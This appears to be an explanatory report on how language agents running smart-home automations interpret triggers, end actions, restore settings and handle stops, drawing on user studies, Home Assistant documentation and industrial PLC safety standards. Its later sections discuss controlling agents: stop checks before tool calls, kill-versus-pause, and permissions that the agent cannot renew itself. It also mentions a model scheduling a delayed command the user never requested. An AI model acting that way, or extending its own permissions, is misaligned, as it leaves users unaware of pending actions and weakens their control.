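That experiment tested "when" and "while" together, so it can't show the effect of each word. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, looked at the words separately. Eleven Italian speakers with no programming experience read 24 everyday scenarios, such as keeping rain out of the house, and completed a rule for each. They chose among five conjunctions (the Italian for "as soon as", "when", "if", "while" and "as long as") and three verb forms ("it rains", "it is raining" and "it starts to rain"), then decided whether the trigger or the action should come first. They explained their choices aloud as they made them.

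"As soon as" suggested an instant to participants, especially with "starts to", and "while" suggested a stretch of time, especially with "is raining". "If" and "when" could mean either. One participant said "when" Carlo speaks means as soon as he starts, but in another scenario used "when it rains" for something that goes on for a while. The plain present tense, as in "it rains", was no clearer.

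"As long as" was more useful for an agent because it made people think about when the action should end. One participant chose it for a rule about a barking dog and added that the noise cancellation would turn off once the barking stopped. Another preferred it for keeping a door closed during study, because the door could then open afterwards. Both seem to have taken the phrase to imply an end condition, and perhaps also a return to the earlier state. An agent told to "keep the door shut as long as I'm studying" has good reason to plan for both.

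Participants often preferred to put the trigger before the action, since the rain comes before the window closes. But several put the action first when it seemed the important part, and nearly all did so in scenarios about safety, such as a fire or driving with headlights on.

A sample of eleven people can suggest what a word means to its users but not how often it misleads them, and English conjunctions may not behave exactly like Italian ones. The wording of the materials also contained cues to the answer. Participants saw actions such as "close the window immediately" in the scenarios about events and "keep the umbrella open" in those about states. Reading "immediately" may well prompt someone to use "as soon as".

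Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, followed this up with 85 non-programmers. Participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, as Huang and Cakmak had recommended. But "when" did not seem to help them tell events from states any better than "if" did. This need not contradict the 2022 experiment, where the improvement may have come from the contrast between "when" and "while", or from "while" alone.

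"If" and "when" are weak evidence of whether a trigger is an event or a state, although they are the words an agent will encounter most often. The verb and the action are better evidence. "When it starts raining, close the window" describes an event, while "when it's raining, keep the window closed" describes a state, even though both use "when".

### Mistakes in finished rules

Palekar and colleagues collected nine classes of error from earlier research and checked whether eight commercial products, as they stood in January 2019, allowed each one. The products were Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier. Five of the classes concern conflicts between rules, chains of rules, missing actions, leaks of private information and untrusted inputs. The other four concern triggers, conditions and reversals.

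| Error | Example | What the eight products did |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Lights come on at six, and no rule turns them off | All eight allowed it |
| Two events joined | "I arrive at work and it is 9am" | Two blocked it; six lacked the features to write it |
| Two states joined | "The door is open and the light is on" | Two blocked it; six lacked the features to write it |
| A missing condition | The porch light goes off at 11pm while the owner is still out | Three allowed it; five lacked the features to add the condition |

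Only SmartRules and Stringify blocked any faulty rules. Stringify showed an error message when a user tried to save a rule that joined two events or two states. SmartRules offered only two forms, "IF any of these events" and "WHILE all of these states", so users could not write the faulty kind of rule. The products that lacked the features look safer in the table than they were. IFTTT, for example, had no way to add "and I am home" to the porch-light rule, so users could not forget to add it, but they still came home to a dark porch.

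All eight products allowed a missing reversal. Palekar and colleagues explain that this is hard to prevent because software can detect that a rule turns something on and no rule turns it off, but not whether the user wanted that. A language agent is better placed to find out, since it has the user's own words and can ask. Even so, agents in the Implicit Intelligence study often left temporary changes in place.

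*Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines 190 threads from the Home Assistant forum, selected from six months of 2022 because the user had posted their rule and accepted a concrete solution. In 129 of them, the user wanted to know why their rule didn't work.

In one of the faulty rules, the user joined the conditions "before sunrise" and "after sunset" with "and" to mean "at night". The software applies both conditions to the same calendar day, so the first holds from midnight until sunrise and the second from sunset until midnight. No moment satisfies both, so the rule never ran. Joining them with "or" would have worked, but English speakers would normally say "and". Other users left out a condition, picked a type of trigger that could not express what they wanted, or lost control of how often or how long an action ran. Some needed help stopping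 an action they had set to repeat.

Anik and colleagues ran six publicly available checking tools on the faulty rules. The tools detected at most 14 of the 129 problems and fixed none, probably because a rule that can never fire may still be valid code. The forum sample leans towards rules that visibly fail, since owners may never post about a light that comes on as planned but then stays on all night.

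People also struggle to repair such rules. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave 30 participants nearly correct sets of rules for a simulated house and observed 84 hours of debugging. Participants often couldn't fix the rules without extra tools, but they did significantly better with software that proposed changes based on evidence of what had gone wrong. In one version, users marked events on a timeline that should or should not have happened. In the other, the software inferred this from what users did by hand, such as closing a blind shortly after a rule had opened it. A language agent could likewise treat a manual correction as evidence that it chose the wrong trigger or left out a guard.

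### How Home Assistant settles it

Home Assistant users have to choose among these meanings, and so does an agent that writes rules for it. Here are four versions of the 20 °C request, with the number of messages each would send for the seven readings.

| What the user wants | How to build it | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| A message every minute while it is above 20 °C | A trigger every minute, with "above 20" as a condition | 4 |
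| A message each time it rises above 20 °C | A trigger on crossing 20 | 2 |
| One message, and no more until the room has cooled below 19.5 °C | The crossing rule turns itself off after the message, and a second rule turns it back on below 19.5 | 1 |
| A message if it stays above 20 °C for three minutes | The crossing trigger, with "For at least" set to three minutes | 0 |

According to Home Assistant's *Temperature crossed threshold* page, "above" excludes the threshold itself. A thermometer that rounded to whole degrees would therefore report 20 for six of the seven readings and never register a crossing. The crossing trigger re-arms as soon as the reading drops below the threshold. It has no setting for a lower re-arming threshold, so the third row needs two rules.

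A "For at least" duration turns a state into an event. "The door is open" is a state, but "the door has been open for five minutes" becomes true at one instant, and a reminder can go out then. It goes out only once, even if the door stays open all night. Durations also filter out brief changes, but they don't replace a re-arming threshold. With a one-minute duration, the crossing rule would still send two messages on the seven readings, because the room stays above 20 °C for more than a minute each time.

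The timer resets whenever the reading leaves the required state, so a motion sensor that flickers can delay "no motion for ten minutes" indefinitely. The timer also resets if the software restarts or reloads its rules, according to Home Assistant's *Numeric state crossed threshold* page. For long waits, Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* page recommends a trigger at the time the rule should continue, plus a check at startup in case the software was down then.

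The choice between edge and level also arises within a running rule. Suppose a rule turns on a heater, waits for the room to pass 20 °C, and turns the heater off. Home Assistant has two ways to wait. "Wait for a trigger" continues only when the temperature rises past 20 °C after the wait begins. If the room is already at 21 °C, the heater stays on until the room has cooled and warmed again, which may never happen with the heater running. "Wait for a template" continues immediately if the condition is already true. Anik and colleagues found users who had confused the two. A time limit can end a wait for a trigger that never occurs, but by default the rule then continues as if the wait had succeeded.

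A trigger can fire again while the rule's earlier run is still going. Home Assistant's *Automation modes* page defines four ways to handle this: single, restart, queued and parallel. *Automation modes in Home Assistant*, a post on frenck.dev by Home Assistant developer Franck Nijhof, illustrates the difference with a rule that turns on a light when a sensor detects motion, waits 30 seconds, and turns the light off. Suppose the sensor reports motion at the start and again after 20 seconds.

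| Mode | What happens to the second trigger | The light |
|---|---|---|
| Single (the default) | The software ignores it | Goes off at 30 seconds |
| Restart | The first run stops and a new one begins | Goes off at 50 seconds |
| Queued | A new run waits for the first to finish | Goes off at 30 seconds, comes straight back on, and goes off at 60 |
| Parallel | A new run starts beside the first | Goes off at 30 seconds, when the first run ends, and stays off |

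Only restart does what the person in the room would want. The default turns the light off ten seconds after they last moved. But restart also fails if someone moves continuously and the sensor stays at "detected", because there is no new change to trigger a restart and the light goes off at 30 seconds. Nijhof's second solution avoids this by using one rule to turn the light on when motion starts and another to turn it off once the sensor has been clear for two minutes.

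Queued mode fits a device that can handle only one command at a time, and parallel mode fits notifications to different people. In single mode, adding a five-minute delay to the end of a rule stops it from running more than once every five minutes. In queued mode, as Nijhof warns on frenck.dev, the software checks a rule's conditions when the trigger fires, but not again when the run reaches the front of the queue. A condition such as "if someone is home" may be false by the time the action runs.

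### When the model shares the confusion

None of these studies tested language models, so we can only infer what a model learns from this history. Models learn from public text, which includes forum threads where people post broken rules, and many sentences in which "when" could mean either an event or a state. In frenck.dev's *More power, less complexity*, Nijhof writes that AI tools sometimes produce a home automation that "looks almost right". He expects models to keep suggesting older patterns for a while because most of them learned from older examples.

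The most likely failure is one that neither the user nor the agent notices. Suppose the room is already at 21 °C when a user says "when it's above 20, notify me". The agent writes a crossing trigger, the usual form for such a rule, and replies, "I'll notify you when it's above 20." The user agrees because those were their own words, but the trigger fires only when the temperature rises past 20, so no notification is sent. A human expert who was more careful with language than the user might have caught the problem, but a model that learned "when" from people like the user may treat the word just as loosely.

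A current model can probably explain edge triggering better than most of its users could, because the same forum threads contain the answers as well as the broken rules, and the documentation covers the difference at length. That is a reason to worry less, but a model that can explain the difference may still not consider it when a request seems as ordinary as "notify me when it's above 20".

An agent can guard against the problem by describing what the rule will do instead of repeating the request. For example, it could say, "I'll message you each time the room rises above 20 °C. It's 21 °C now, so you won't hear from me until it has cooled down and warmed up again." The user can then object if that isn't what they meant. The agent can also show what the rule would have done with past readings, much as Zhang and colleagues showed participants what a proposed change would have done in the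 simulated house. A user told that the rule would have sent 14 messages yesterday will know at once whether it is the rule they wanted.

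## Setting the end and putting things back

Once a trigger has started an action, something has to end it. If a user asks for the heater in a cold bathroom, it could turn off after an hour, at seven o'clock, or when the room reaches 22 °C. It could also run for 15 minutes at a time and turn off unless something renews the request. All four methods may give much the same result when everything works, but they behave differently when a clock is wrong, a sensor fails or the harness restarts.

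### Four ways to stop

| When the heater goes off | Clock an hour slow | Thermometer stuck at 18 °C | Harness restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an hour | No effect, if the harness counts elapsed time | No effect | Stays on, if the count was only in memory |
| At seven o'clock | Goes off at eight | No effect | Stays on, if the harness was down at seven |
| When the room reaches 22 °C | No effect | Never goes off | Goes off at the next check once the room is warm |
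| After 15 minutes without a renewal | No effect, if the heater counts elapsed time | Depends on what the renewal requires | Goes off within 15 minutes, if renewals stop and the heater keeps the count |

A timer for a fixed duration doesn't need to know the time of day, but its count has to survive a restart. The harness can save the finishing time to disk, though the timer then depends on the clock.

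Older thermostats often showed the wrong time. Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats* describes a survey in which 20% of homes had the wrong time set, and according to Scientific American's *Smart Thermostats Outwit Users*, those clocks were off by over an hour. Phones and computers get the time from a network, but even a correct clock causes trouble twice a year. 1:30 a.m. happens twice when British clocks go back in October and not at all when they go forward in March.

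A restart can also keep a timed action from ending. According to Home Assistant's *Timer* page, a countdown survives a restart only if the user turns on an option that is off by default. Even then, if the countdown runs out while the software is down, a rule that waits for "timer finished" won't run at startup. If a bathroom fan has a 20-minute timer, and Home Assistant goes down for an update at minute 15 and comes back at minute 25, the fan keeps running until somebody notices. Cancelling the timer can also leave the fan on, because a cancelled timer never counts as finished. When the harness starts up, it has to compare every saved end time with the current time and carry out any actions that were due while it was down.

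It is safer to tell the device when to stop in the same command that starts it. Home Assistant's *Turn on with timer* action does this for Switcher power devices, which then turn themselves off even if the harness crashes. Its *Activate timer mode* action for Watts thermostats similarly takes a temperature and a duration of up to 1,440 minutes in one command.

Computer scientists call a limited period that lapses unless renewed a lease. Home routers lend network addresses this way. A phone that leaves the house stops renewing its address, and the router can eventually give it to another device. A heater with a 15-minute lease that the harness renews every five minutes would go off at most 15 minutes after the harness crashed. (Watchdog timers in industrial controllers work on a similar principle.)

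A lease also ends the action if the network fails for 20 minutes while the user still wants the heat. That is acceptable for a bathroom heater but not for one that keeps pipes from freezing. Automatic renewals show only that a program is running, so a person has to renew the lease to confirm that someone still wants the heat. A daily or weekly renewal is more realistic, because few people would put up with a question every 15 minutes.

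### A time limit behind the condition

"Until the room reaches 20 °C" is often closer to what the user wants than any number of minutes, but it depends on a working sensor and a room that can get that warm. If the thermometer is broken, even a heater that is powerful enough could run all winter, like the undersized one in the earlier example, although the room reached 20 °C on the first evening.

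A time limit handles both failures, and the agent doesn't have to detect which one has occurred. If the room is at 16 °C and usually takes two hours to reach 20, the agent might set a limit of three hours. If the thermometer breaks, the heater then runs for about an hour longer than necessary. A two-hour limit would sometimes shut the heater off too early on unusually cold days, while a twelve-hour limit would let it run needlessly all night. The limit must not rely on the same thermometer, and ideally the heater itself would enforce it.

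When the agent turns the heater off because the time limit has passed, it should tell the user, since the room may still be cold: "The bedroom only reached 18 °C after three hours, so I've turned the heater off." For the heater protecting the pipes, the agent should instead leave it on and send an alert.

### Permissions that run out

People can limit how long an agent's permission lasts, as well as how long an action lasts, as in "you can unlock the door for the dog walker this week". The agent has to check that the permission still holds each time it unlocks the door, not just when it makes the rule. A permission that lapses unless renewed is useful because the owner may forget to withdraw it. Someone entitled to give the permission has to renew it, because the limit would have no effect if the agent could extend its own permission.

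An expired permission can also prevent an agent from undoing a change. Suppose a guest may control the heating until noon on Sunday, and at eleven asks for 23 °C for two hours. If the harness checks the guest's permission at one o'clock, it will refuse the command to turn the heating down, and the house will stay at 23 °C. The harness can avoid this by authorising the reversal when it authorises the change, or by ending the change at noon.

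### Home Assistant's delayed commands

Home Assistant's voice assistant, Assist, has accepted commands such as "turn off the lights in 10 minutes" since June 2024. According to *Voice Chapter 7*, Home Assistant's announcement of the feature, Assist processes the text of the command when the time is up. Users can't cancel or modify these commands, according to the same announcement, although they can do both with an ordinary voice timer.

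That was still true in November 2026, according to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* page. Someone who says "turn off the lights in the living room in 5 minutes" and then decides to keep reading has to wait for the lights to go off and then turn them back on.

Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026) describes a new timer list in version 2026.12, released on 2 December, for some voice satellites, the standalone devices that people talk to. Users can now view, extend, pause or cancel a satellite's ordinary timers on a dashboard, which they previously had to do by voice. The notes mention no such change for delayed commands.

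Delayed commands can also be hard to see. In a forum thread from May 2026, *Assist + timers doesn't seem to work*, a user typed "turn off irrigation1_zone1 in 10 minutes", asked about the status shortly afterwards, and found no timer. Another user posted a log of a similar command for a light. Assist replied "Command will be executed in 2 minutes", and the light came on, although no timer entity existed. The irrigation command may also have been scheduled, but without a visible timer the user couldn't be sure the water would stop.

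In *Turn on device just for a specific period using voice assistant*, a user wanted the air conditioning on for a couple of hours at bedtime. Google Home could do this with one sentence, but Home Assistant needed two commands. "Turn on" called the HassTurnOn function, and "turn off after 2 hours" called HassStartTimer. A language agent could make both calls from one sentence, but if it makes only the first, or the timer fails, the air conditioning runs all night. A single function that required a duration would prevent this.

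Others in the thread suggested that the user write a script that takes a device and a time. One opposed adding a built-in function because OpenAI's models accept only a limited number of tools, and theirs stopped working altogether when they added the 129th. Giving the existing "turn on" function an optional duration would avoid adding a tool, and is close to what the user had proposed.

Language models can create delayed commands too. In an example from *Voice Chapter 7*, a user says "I'm going to bed early tonight", and the model might send itself a delayed command to start the bedtime routine sooner. The user never asked for a delay and may not know that a command is waiting. If they stay up after all, the lights may go off, and they could not have cancelled the command even if they had known about it.

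### Thermostats on hold

Programmable thermostats have for decades let people choose how long a manual temperature change lasts. A temporary hold keeps the new setting until the next scheduled change, according to Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?*. A permanent hold overrides the schedule and keeps the setting indefinitely.

Many households have left their thermostats on permanent hold. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) reports data that the manufacturer Carrier collected from connected thermostats in New York and California. The researchers also surveyed 20 low-income families in Wisconsin, and a home-insulation organisation photographed the families' thermostats. For *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats* (2015), Pritoni, Meier and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks,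 to answer a survey and offered them another $2 for a readable photograph of their thermostat. They kept 192 responses and 30 photographs.

| Source | Evidence | Share on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier data in Meier and colleagues | Readings from 35,471 thermostats | 53% overall, 35% in California |
| Wisconsin survey by Meier and colleagues | Photographs from 20 homes | 45% |
| Pritoni and colleagues | 30 photographs from an online survey | 33%, give or take 17 points |

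The Carrier figure is the most reliable of the three because it comes from many devices and doesn't depend on self-reports. In Wisconsin, 85% of families said they used the programming features, but the photographs showed a running program in only 30% of homes. In Pritoni and colleagues' survey, half of the people whose photographs showed a hold had also said they used the programs, though that is only about five people.

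A single reading or photograph can't show how long a hold has lasted or whether the household wants it. Pritoni and colleagues found that 57% of households had someone at home nearly all the time. A constant temperature may suit those households, but the gap between what people said and what their thermostats were doing suggests that some people had forgotten the hold or never understood it.

These figures are also old. The Carrier data date from 2003 at the latest, and newer thermostats make it easier to choose when a hold ends. *How to Set Hold Action Duration on ecobee Thermostat* lists holds that last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled activity, or "until I change it", and users can also choose to be asked each time. One Google model, the Nest Thermostat, goes further and allows an indefinite hold only for the energy-saving Eco setting, according to Google's *Hold the temperature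 on your thermostat*.

Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker's *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (2024) uses ecobee data from 701 houses and describes holds as usually lasting two to four hours. These households had bought smart thermostats and volunteered their data, so they may be more attentive than most. Forgotten holds may also waste less energy than the older figures suggest. Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner's *Exploring smart thermostat users' schedule override behaviors and the energy consequences* (2020) analysed data from 20,000 ecobee thermostats. According to Kaspar and colleagues, it found increases of 2% to 4% in energy use in only a small part of the data.

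People are likely to keep whatever end a device or agent chooses by default. In Méndez, Meier and colleagues' *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), 63.4% of 1,263 Californian households used only the factory schedules, and their settings showed no drift over nine years. An agent that sets no end for a heating change therefore can't count on the household to add one later.

Ending a hold automatically can also surprise people. According to Mysa's *Schedule Holds* page, someone who turns the heating off at the thermostat before a holiday must also choose a hold, or the next scheduled event will turn the heating back on.

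### Restoring one change

When a thermostat's hold ends, the temperature returns to its schedule. Most other settings have no schedule to return to, so the agent has to remember the old value. For example, if the heating is set to a constant 19 °C and someone asks at five o'clock for 22 °C until seven, the agent has to remember 19 °C to restore it at seven. Agents in the Implicit Intelligence study often failed to remember the old value.

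1. The agent reads the current setting, 19.
2. The harness saves a record to disk with the old value (19), the new value (22) and the end (seven o'clock).
3. The agent sets the heating to 22 and reads it back to make sure the change worked.
4. At seven, or at the next startup if the harness was down at seven, the harness reads the setting again.
5. If the setting is still 22, the harness puts it back to 19. If it is anything else, somebody has changed it, and the harness leaves it alone.
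6. The harness checks the result and closes the record.

The harness has to save the record before it changes the heating. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps would leave nothing to show that 22 °C was temporary. If the harness saves the record first and then crashes, the heating is still at 19 °C at seven, so the check correctly does nothing.

Some devices round their settings. A thermostat that works in half degrees might turn a request for 22.3 into 22.5. If the harness compared the setting at seven with the requested 22.3, it would treat the rounding as somebody's adjustment, so it should use the value it read back in step 3 instead.

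The check can also miss someone's decision to keep the current setting. If a housemate sees 22 on the display at half past six and presses "hold" to keep it there, the number doesn't change, so the harness still lowers the heating at seven. If the device logs who last touched the setting, that log would catch this. Otherwise the agent could announce the reversal a few minutes beforehand so people can object.

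One command may change several settings, so the agent should read everything the command might affect before and after running it. In the shared AirPods scenario, for example, switching the phone to mono also paused a podcast.

### When two changes overlap

Suppose Anna asks for 22 °C from five until seven, and Ben asks for 24 °C from six until eight. The heating was at 19 °C before either change. The agent saves 19 °C for Anna's change and 22 °C for Ben's, because the heating is already at 22 °C at six.

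| Time | What happens | Always restore the saved value | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Keep a list of active changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Anna's change begins | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 6:00 | Ben's change begins | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 7:00 | Anna's change ends | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| 8:00 | Ben's change ends | 22 | 22 | 19 |

If the agent always restores the saved value, Ben loses an hour of heat, and then at eight the heating goes up to 22 and stays there all night, which nobody asked for. The check in step 5 gives Ben his full hour, but the heating still stays at 22 all night. At eight the setting is still 24, as the agent left it, so the agent restores the 22 it saved when it handled Ben's request. That 22 was Anna's temporary setting, which should have ended an hour earlier.

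Restoring saved values would have worked if Ben's change had ended first. If it had ended at half past six, for example, the agent would have gone back to 22 then and to 19 at seven. This method fails when the older change ends while the newer one is still running.

The harness can avoid this by saving the ordinary setting once, separately, and keeping a list of the temporary changes in force. Whenever a change starts or ends, it recalculates the setting from the list. In this example, the newest active change applies, or the ordinary setting if the list is empty. At seven the harness removes Anna's change and uses Ben's, which is still active. At eight it removes Ben's and returns the heating to 19.

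The same problem can occur when both people want the same thing. Suppose the hall light is off, Anna asks for it to be on from seven to nine, and Ben asks for it to be on from eight to ten. If the agent always restores the saved value, the light goes off at nine, comes back on at ten, and stays on until morning. With the check, it goes off at nine, an hour too early for Ben, and stays off. With a list, it stays on until ten.

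A list still needs a rule for conflicting changes. Letting the newest change win seems reasonable for heating, but if one routine silences a phone for a meeting and another silences it for a nap, the phone should stay silent until both have ended. The harness also needs a rule for when someone turns the dial to 20 at half past seven, because the setting alone doesn't show whether they want 20 for the evening or as the new normal. An agent could ask, or treat the adjustment as temporary and tell the household when it will end.

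If there is a schedule, the harness should take the ordinary setting from it when the last change ends. Suppose the heating is at 19 degrees, someone raises it from nine until eleven in the evening, and the schedule lowers the ordinary setting to 16 at ten. At eleven, the harness should set the heating to 16. Restoring the outdated 19 could keep the house too warm all night.

### Actions with nothing to restore

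An agent can restore a thermostat setting, but not the fuel used in the meantime. It can cancel some purchases, perhaps for a fee. It can relock a door after ten minutes, but that won't remove anyone who has already walked in. It can't take back a text message that somebody has read.

When an action can't be undone, an end condition can only stop it from being repeated. If a traveller says "text Maya every hour until I land", landing stops further messages but doesn't recall those already sent. The agent should be more careful about starting such a rule than about changing a setting. It might show the user the first message, and it should limit the number of messages in case it never detects the landing.

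Restarts are also harder to handle. If the harness crashes after sending a message but before recording it, its records will look the same as if it had crashed before sending. If it retries, Maya may get the message twice, and if it doesn't, she may never get it. The harness can usually find out whether the message went out by checking the list of sent messages. For payments, it can attach a unique identifier to each order, so that a service that supports this recognises a repeat and charges only once.

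A delay before the action gives the user a chance to change their mind. Email programs that offer "undo send" hold the message for a few seconds so the user can cancel it before it goes out. An agent could delay orders and messages in the same way, provided the user can see what is waiting and cancel it. According to Home Assistant's documentation, its delayed commands don't allow this.

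## How industrial controllers stop machines

A press or conveyor that fails to stop can injure someone, so engineers have worked out in detail what should start a machine, keep it going and stop it. Many factories control their machines with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read switches and sensors and turn devices such as motors and valves on and off. According to *Ladder Logic*, a chapter of the textbook Lessons In Electric Circuits, the first PLCs came out in the late 1960s to replace panels of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Engineers still write many PLC programs as diagrams that look like relay circuits.

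### Starting and stopping a motor

A PLC runs its program in a loop. In each pass, called a scan, it reads its inputs, works through the program from top to bottom, and then sets its outputs. A scan might take 10 milliseconds. One line is enough to start and stop a motor with two buttons:

```
every scan:
    motor = (start_pressed or motor) and stop_closed
```

The `motor` on the right is the value from the previous scan. `stop_closed` is true while current flows through the stop button, and pressing the button cuts the current.

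| Scan | What happens | start_pressed | stop_closed | Motor before | Motor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | no | yes | off | off |
| 2 | Someone presses start | yes | yes | off | on |
| 3 | They let go | no | yes | on | on |
| 4 | Someone presses stop | no | no | on | off |
| 5 | They let go | no | yes | off | off |
| 6 | Someone presses both | yes | no | off | off |

A real button press lasts many scans, but the result is the same. In scan 3 the motor's own "on" value keeps it running, which engineers call a seal-in circuit. Without `or motor`, the motor would run only while someone held the start button. In scan 5 the stop button has sprung back, but the motor stays off because pressing stop cleared the value that was keeping it on.

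### Pulses, latches and timers

A one-shot is a form of edge triggering that turns the start of a signal into a pulse lasting one scan. Rockwell Automation's *One Shot (ONS)* describes an instruction that is true only when a variable rises from false to true. If a worker presses a button for a fifth of a second to count a box, the PLC reads the button as pressed for about 20 scans, and without a one-shot it would count about 20 boxes.

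A set and reset latch uses two instructions. "Set" turns a value on, and the value stays on, even after the set signal ends, until "reset" turns it off.

Timers come in three standard kinds. Here is what each does with a setting of 20 seconds.

| Timer | Output | If the signal lasts 5 s | If the signal lasts 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-delay | Comes on once the signal has lasted 20 s, and goes off with it | Never on | On for 40 s |
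| Off-delay | Comes on with the signal, and goes off 20 s after it ends | On for 25 s | On for 80 s |
| Pulse | Comes on with the signal, and goes off 20 s later regardless | On for 20 s | On for 20 s |

If the signal comes back while an off-delay timer is counting, the timer starts again. A pulse timer ignores any change in the signal until its pulse is over.

These elements are simple, but they can combine badly. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, examine a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial controller board. Pressing a button should turn the light on if it is off, and off if it is on. The program does this in two steps, which amount to:

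```
if button_just_pressed and not light_on: light_on = true
if button_just_pressed and light_on: light_on = false
```

If the light is off, the first line turns it on. The second line then turns it off in the same scan, because it is now on. The PLC sets its outputs only at the end of the scan, so the light doesn't flicker, and the buttons never work. An agent could make the same mistake with two household rules that run one after the other.

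The program's motion sensor does work, through a 20-second off-delay timer. But the timer responds only when the sensor switches on. If someone keeps moving and the sensor stays on, the light goes out after 20 seconds, much as the Home Assistant light did despite restart mode.

### Broken wires and power cuts

The stop button in the table is normally closed, which means it carries current until someone presses it. If its wire breaks, `stop_closed` becomes false, as in scan 4, and the motor stops. If the button instead sent a signal only when pressed, nobody would know about a broken wire until they pressed stop and the motor kept running. Lessons In Electric Circuits recommends the normally closed design because wires and switches are more likely to fail by breaking the circuit than in any other way.

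After a power cut, a PLC normally resets its stored values to zero. A seal-in circuit therefore drops out, and the motor stays off until someone presses start. A retentive latch keeps its value without power, so the motor may start by itself when the power returns, perhaps while someone is clearing a jam. AtlanticOER's *Basic Memory Circuits*, another textbook chapter, advises programmers to use retentive latches only where a machine must remember its previous state. It reports that people describe machines full of latches as having "a mind of their own", because switching the power off and on may not return them to a known state.

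The programmer also has to decide what happens if the start and stop signals arrive together. In scan 6 the stop signal wins. Moving one bracket changes that:

```
motor = start_pressed or (motor and stop_closed)
```

If start has priority over stop, a motor runs for as long as someone holds the start button, even if someone else is pressing stop. With a latch, the result can depend on the order of the instructions. In Allen-Bradley controllers, whichever of set and reset comes later in the program overwrites the other. AtlanticOER recommends giving stop priority in general because it is safer. Alarms are usually the exception, since a reset signal shouldn't hide a fault that is still there.

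### Emergency stops

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines as follows.

| Category | What happens to the power | For use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts it immediately | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then goes off | Yes |
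| 2 | It stays on during the stop and afterwards | No |

The last column comes from wenglor's *Stop Category*, which limits category 2 to changes of operating mode. A robot arm in a category 2 stop is motionless, but its motors still have power.

A heavy fan can coast for a long time after its power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) explains that powered braking can stop such a load sooner. A load that might topple needs to slow down gradually. According to the same article, most emergency stops are category 1.

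ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops. It requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, that the stop overrides every other function, and that it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may have any effect on what it stopped. Designers must also let people decide to press the button without first thinking through the consequences.

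Resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that a reset only prepares the machine for a restart, which needs a separate, deliberate command. People may reset the stop only at the device where someone triggered it, and only once the danger has gone. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a safety program that can also block a restart after the controller powers up.

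Pilz takes the rule about starting machines from the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals. The new regulation's safety requirements include a heading for failures of the power supply or the communication network. An agent is more likely to face a network failure than a power failure, because it often runs on a different computer from the device it controls.

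Two other safeguards work without anyone pressing stop. A hold-to-run control lets a machine move only while someone keeps pressing it, as the motor circuit would without its seal-in. A watchdog timer guards against a program that hangs, much as a lease does for a heater. The program has to restart the timer regularly, usually on every scan. If it doesn't, the controller puts its outputs into a preset state, often off.

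### Applying the rules to an agent

These rules suggest requirements for the instructions an agent stores.

| On a machine | For a stored instruction |
|---|---|
| A seal-in circuit drops out when the power fails | After a restart, the harness doesn't resume a risky action without a fresh command |
| Stop wins over start | If "stop" and "start" arrive together, the action stops |
| A broken stop wire stops the motor | If the harness can no longer receive a "stop" from the user, it ends the action |
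| An emergency stop overrides everything until someone resets it | A stop blocks scheduled jobs and new triggers, as well as the action in progress |
| A reset doesn't start the machine | Lifting a stop leaves the old instructions off until someone turns them back on |
| The machine moves only while someone holds the control | A risky action continues only while the user keeps confirming it |
| A watchdog ends a hung program | The device or another program ends the action if the harness goes silent |

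The restart rule needs care because stored instructions, like retentive latches, survive a crash. If the harness reloads them from disk when it restarts, it will resume whatever it was doing. Suppose someone asks at 6:00 for an hour of heat in the bathroom. The heater goes off when the harness crashes at 6:10, and the harness comes back at 6:40. Somebody may have hung towels over the cold heater in the meantime, so the harness should keep it off and ask. Only overdue stops should go ahead without a new command.

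A stop also has to take effect quickly. Schneider Electric requires the controller to process the emergency-stop command in every cycle, ahead of all other commands. A language model can spend minutes on a single reply, and it may misread a "stop" that arrives as one more message in the conversation. It would be safer for the harness to check for a stop before each tool call and block the call if it finds one.

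The three stop categories have rough equivalents for language agents. Immediately killing the agent's process and revoking its access resembles category 0. Letting it finish the current step before revoking its access resembles category 1. A pause button that leaves the agent's access in place resembles category 2. Pausing suits a user who wants to reword an instruction, but it is a poor choice if the agent is misbehaving, because a forgotten timer could restart the agent with all its permissions.

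### Where the comparison breaks down

Even in industry, turning everything off isn't always safe. If a machine needs cooling water, the valve should open when its power fails, so Lessons In Electric Circuits recommends a valve that needs power to stay closed. Circuit breakers on the electricity grid are a harder case, because if a broken control wire tripped the breaker, a small fault could cut off hospitals and water treatment plants. Power engineers have generally chosen to leave the breaker closed when the wire breaks, although this means that it won't trip in a real overload until someone finds the broken wire. The chapter describes this choice as not ideal, but no worse than the alternative.

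Similarly, a household heater that keeps pipes from freezing should resume by itself after a restart. An agent therefore can't apply one safe state to every instruction. It needs to choose a safe state when it creates each instruction, rather than during a fault, and store the two together.

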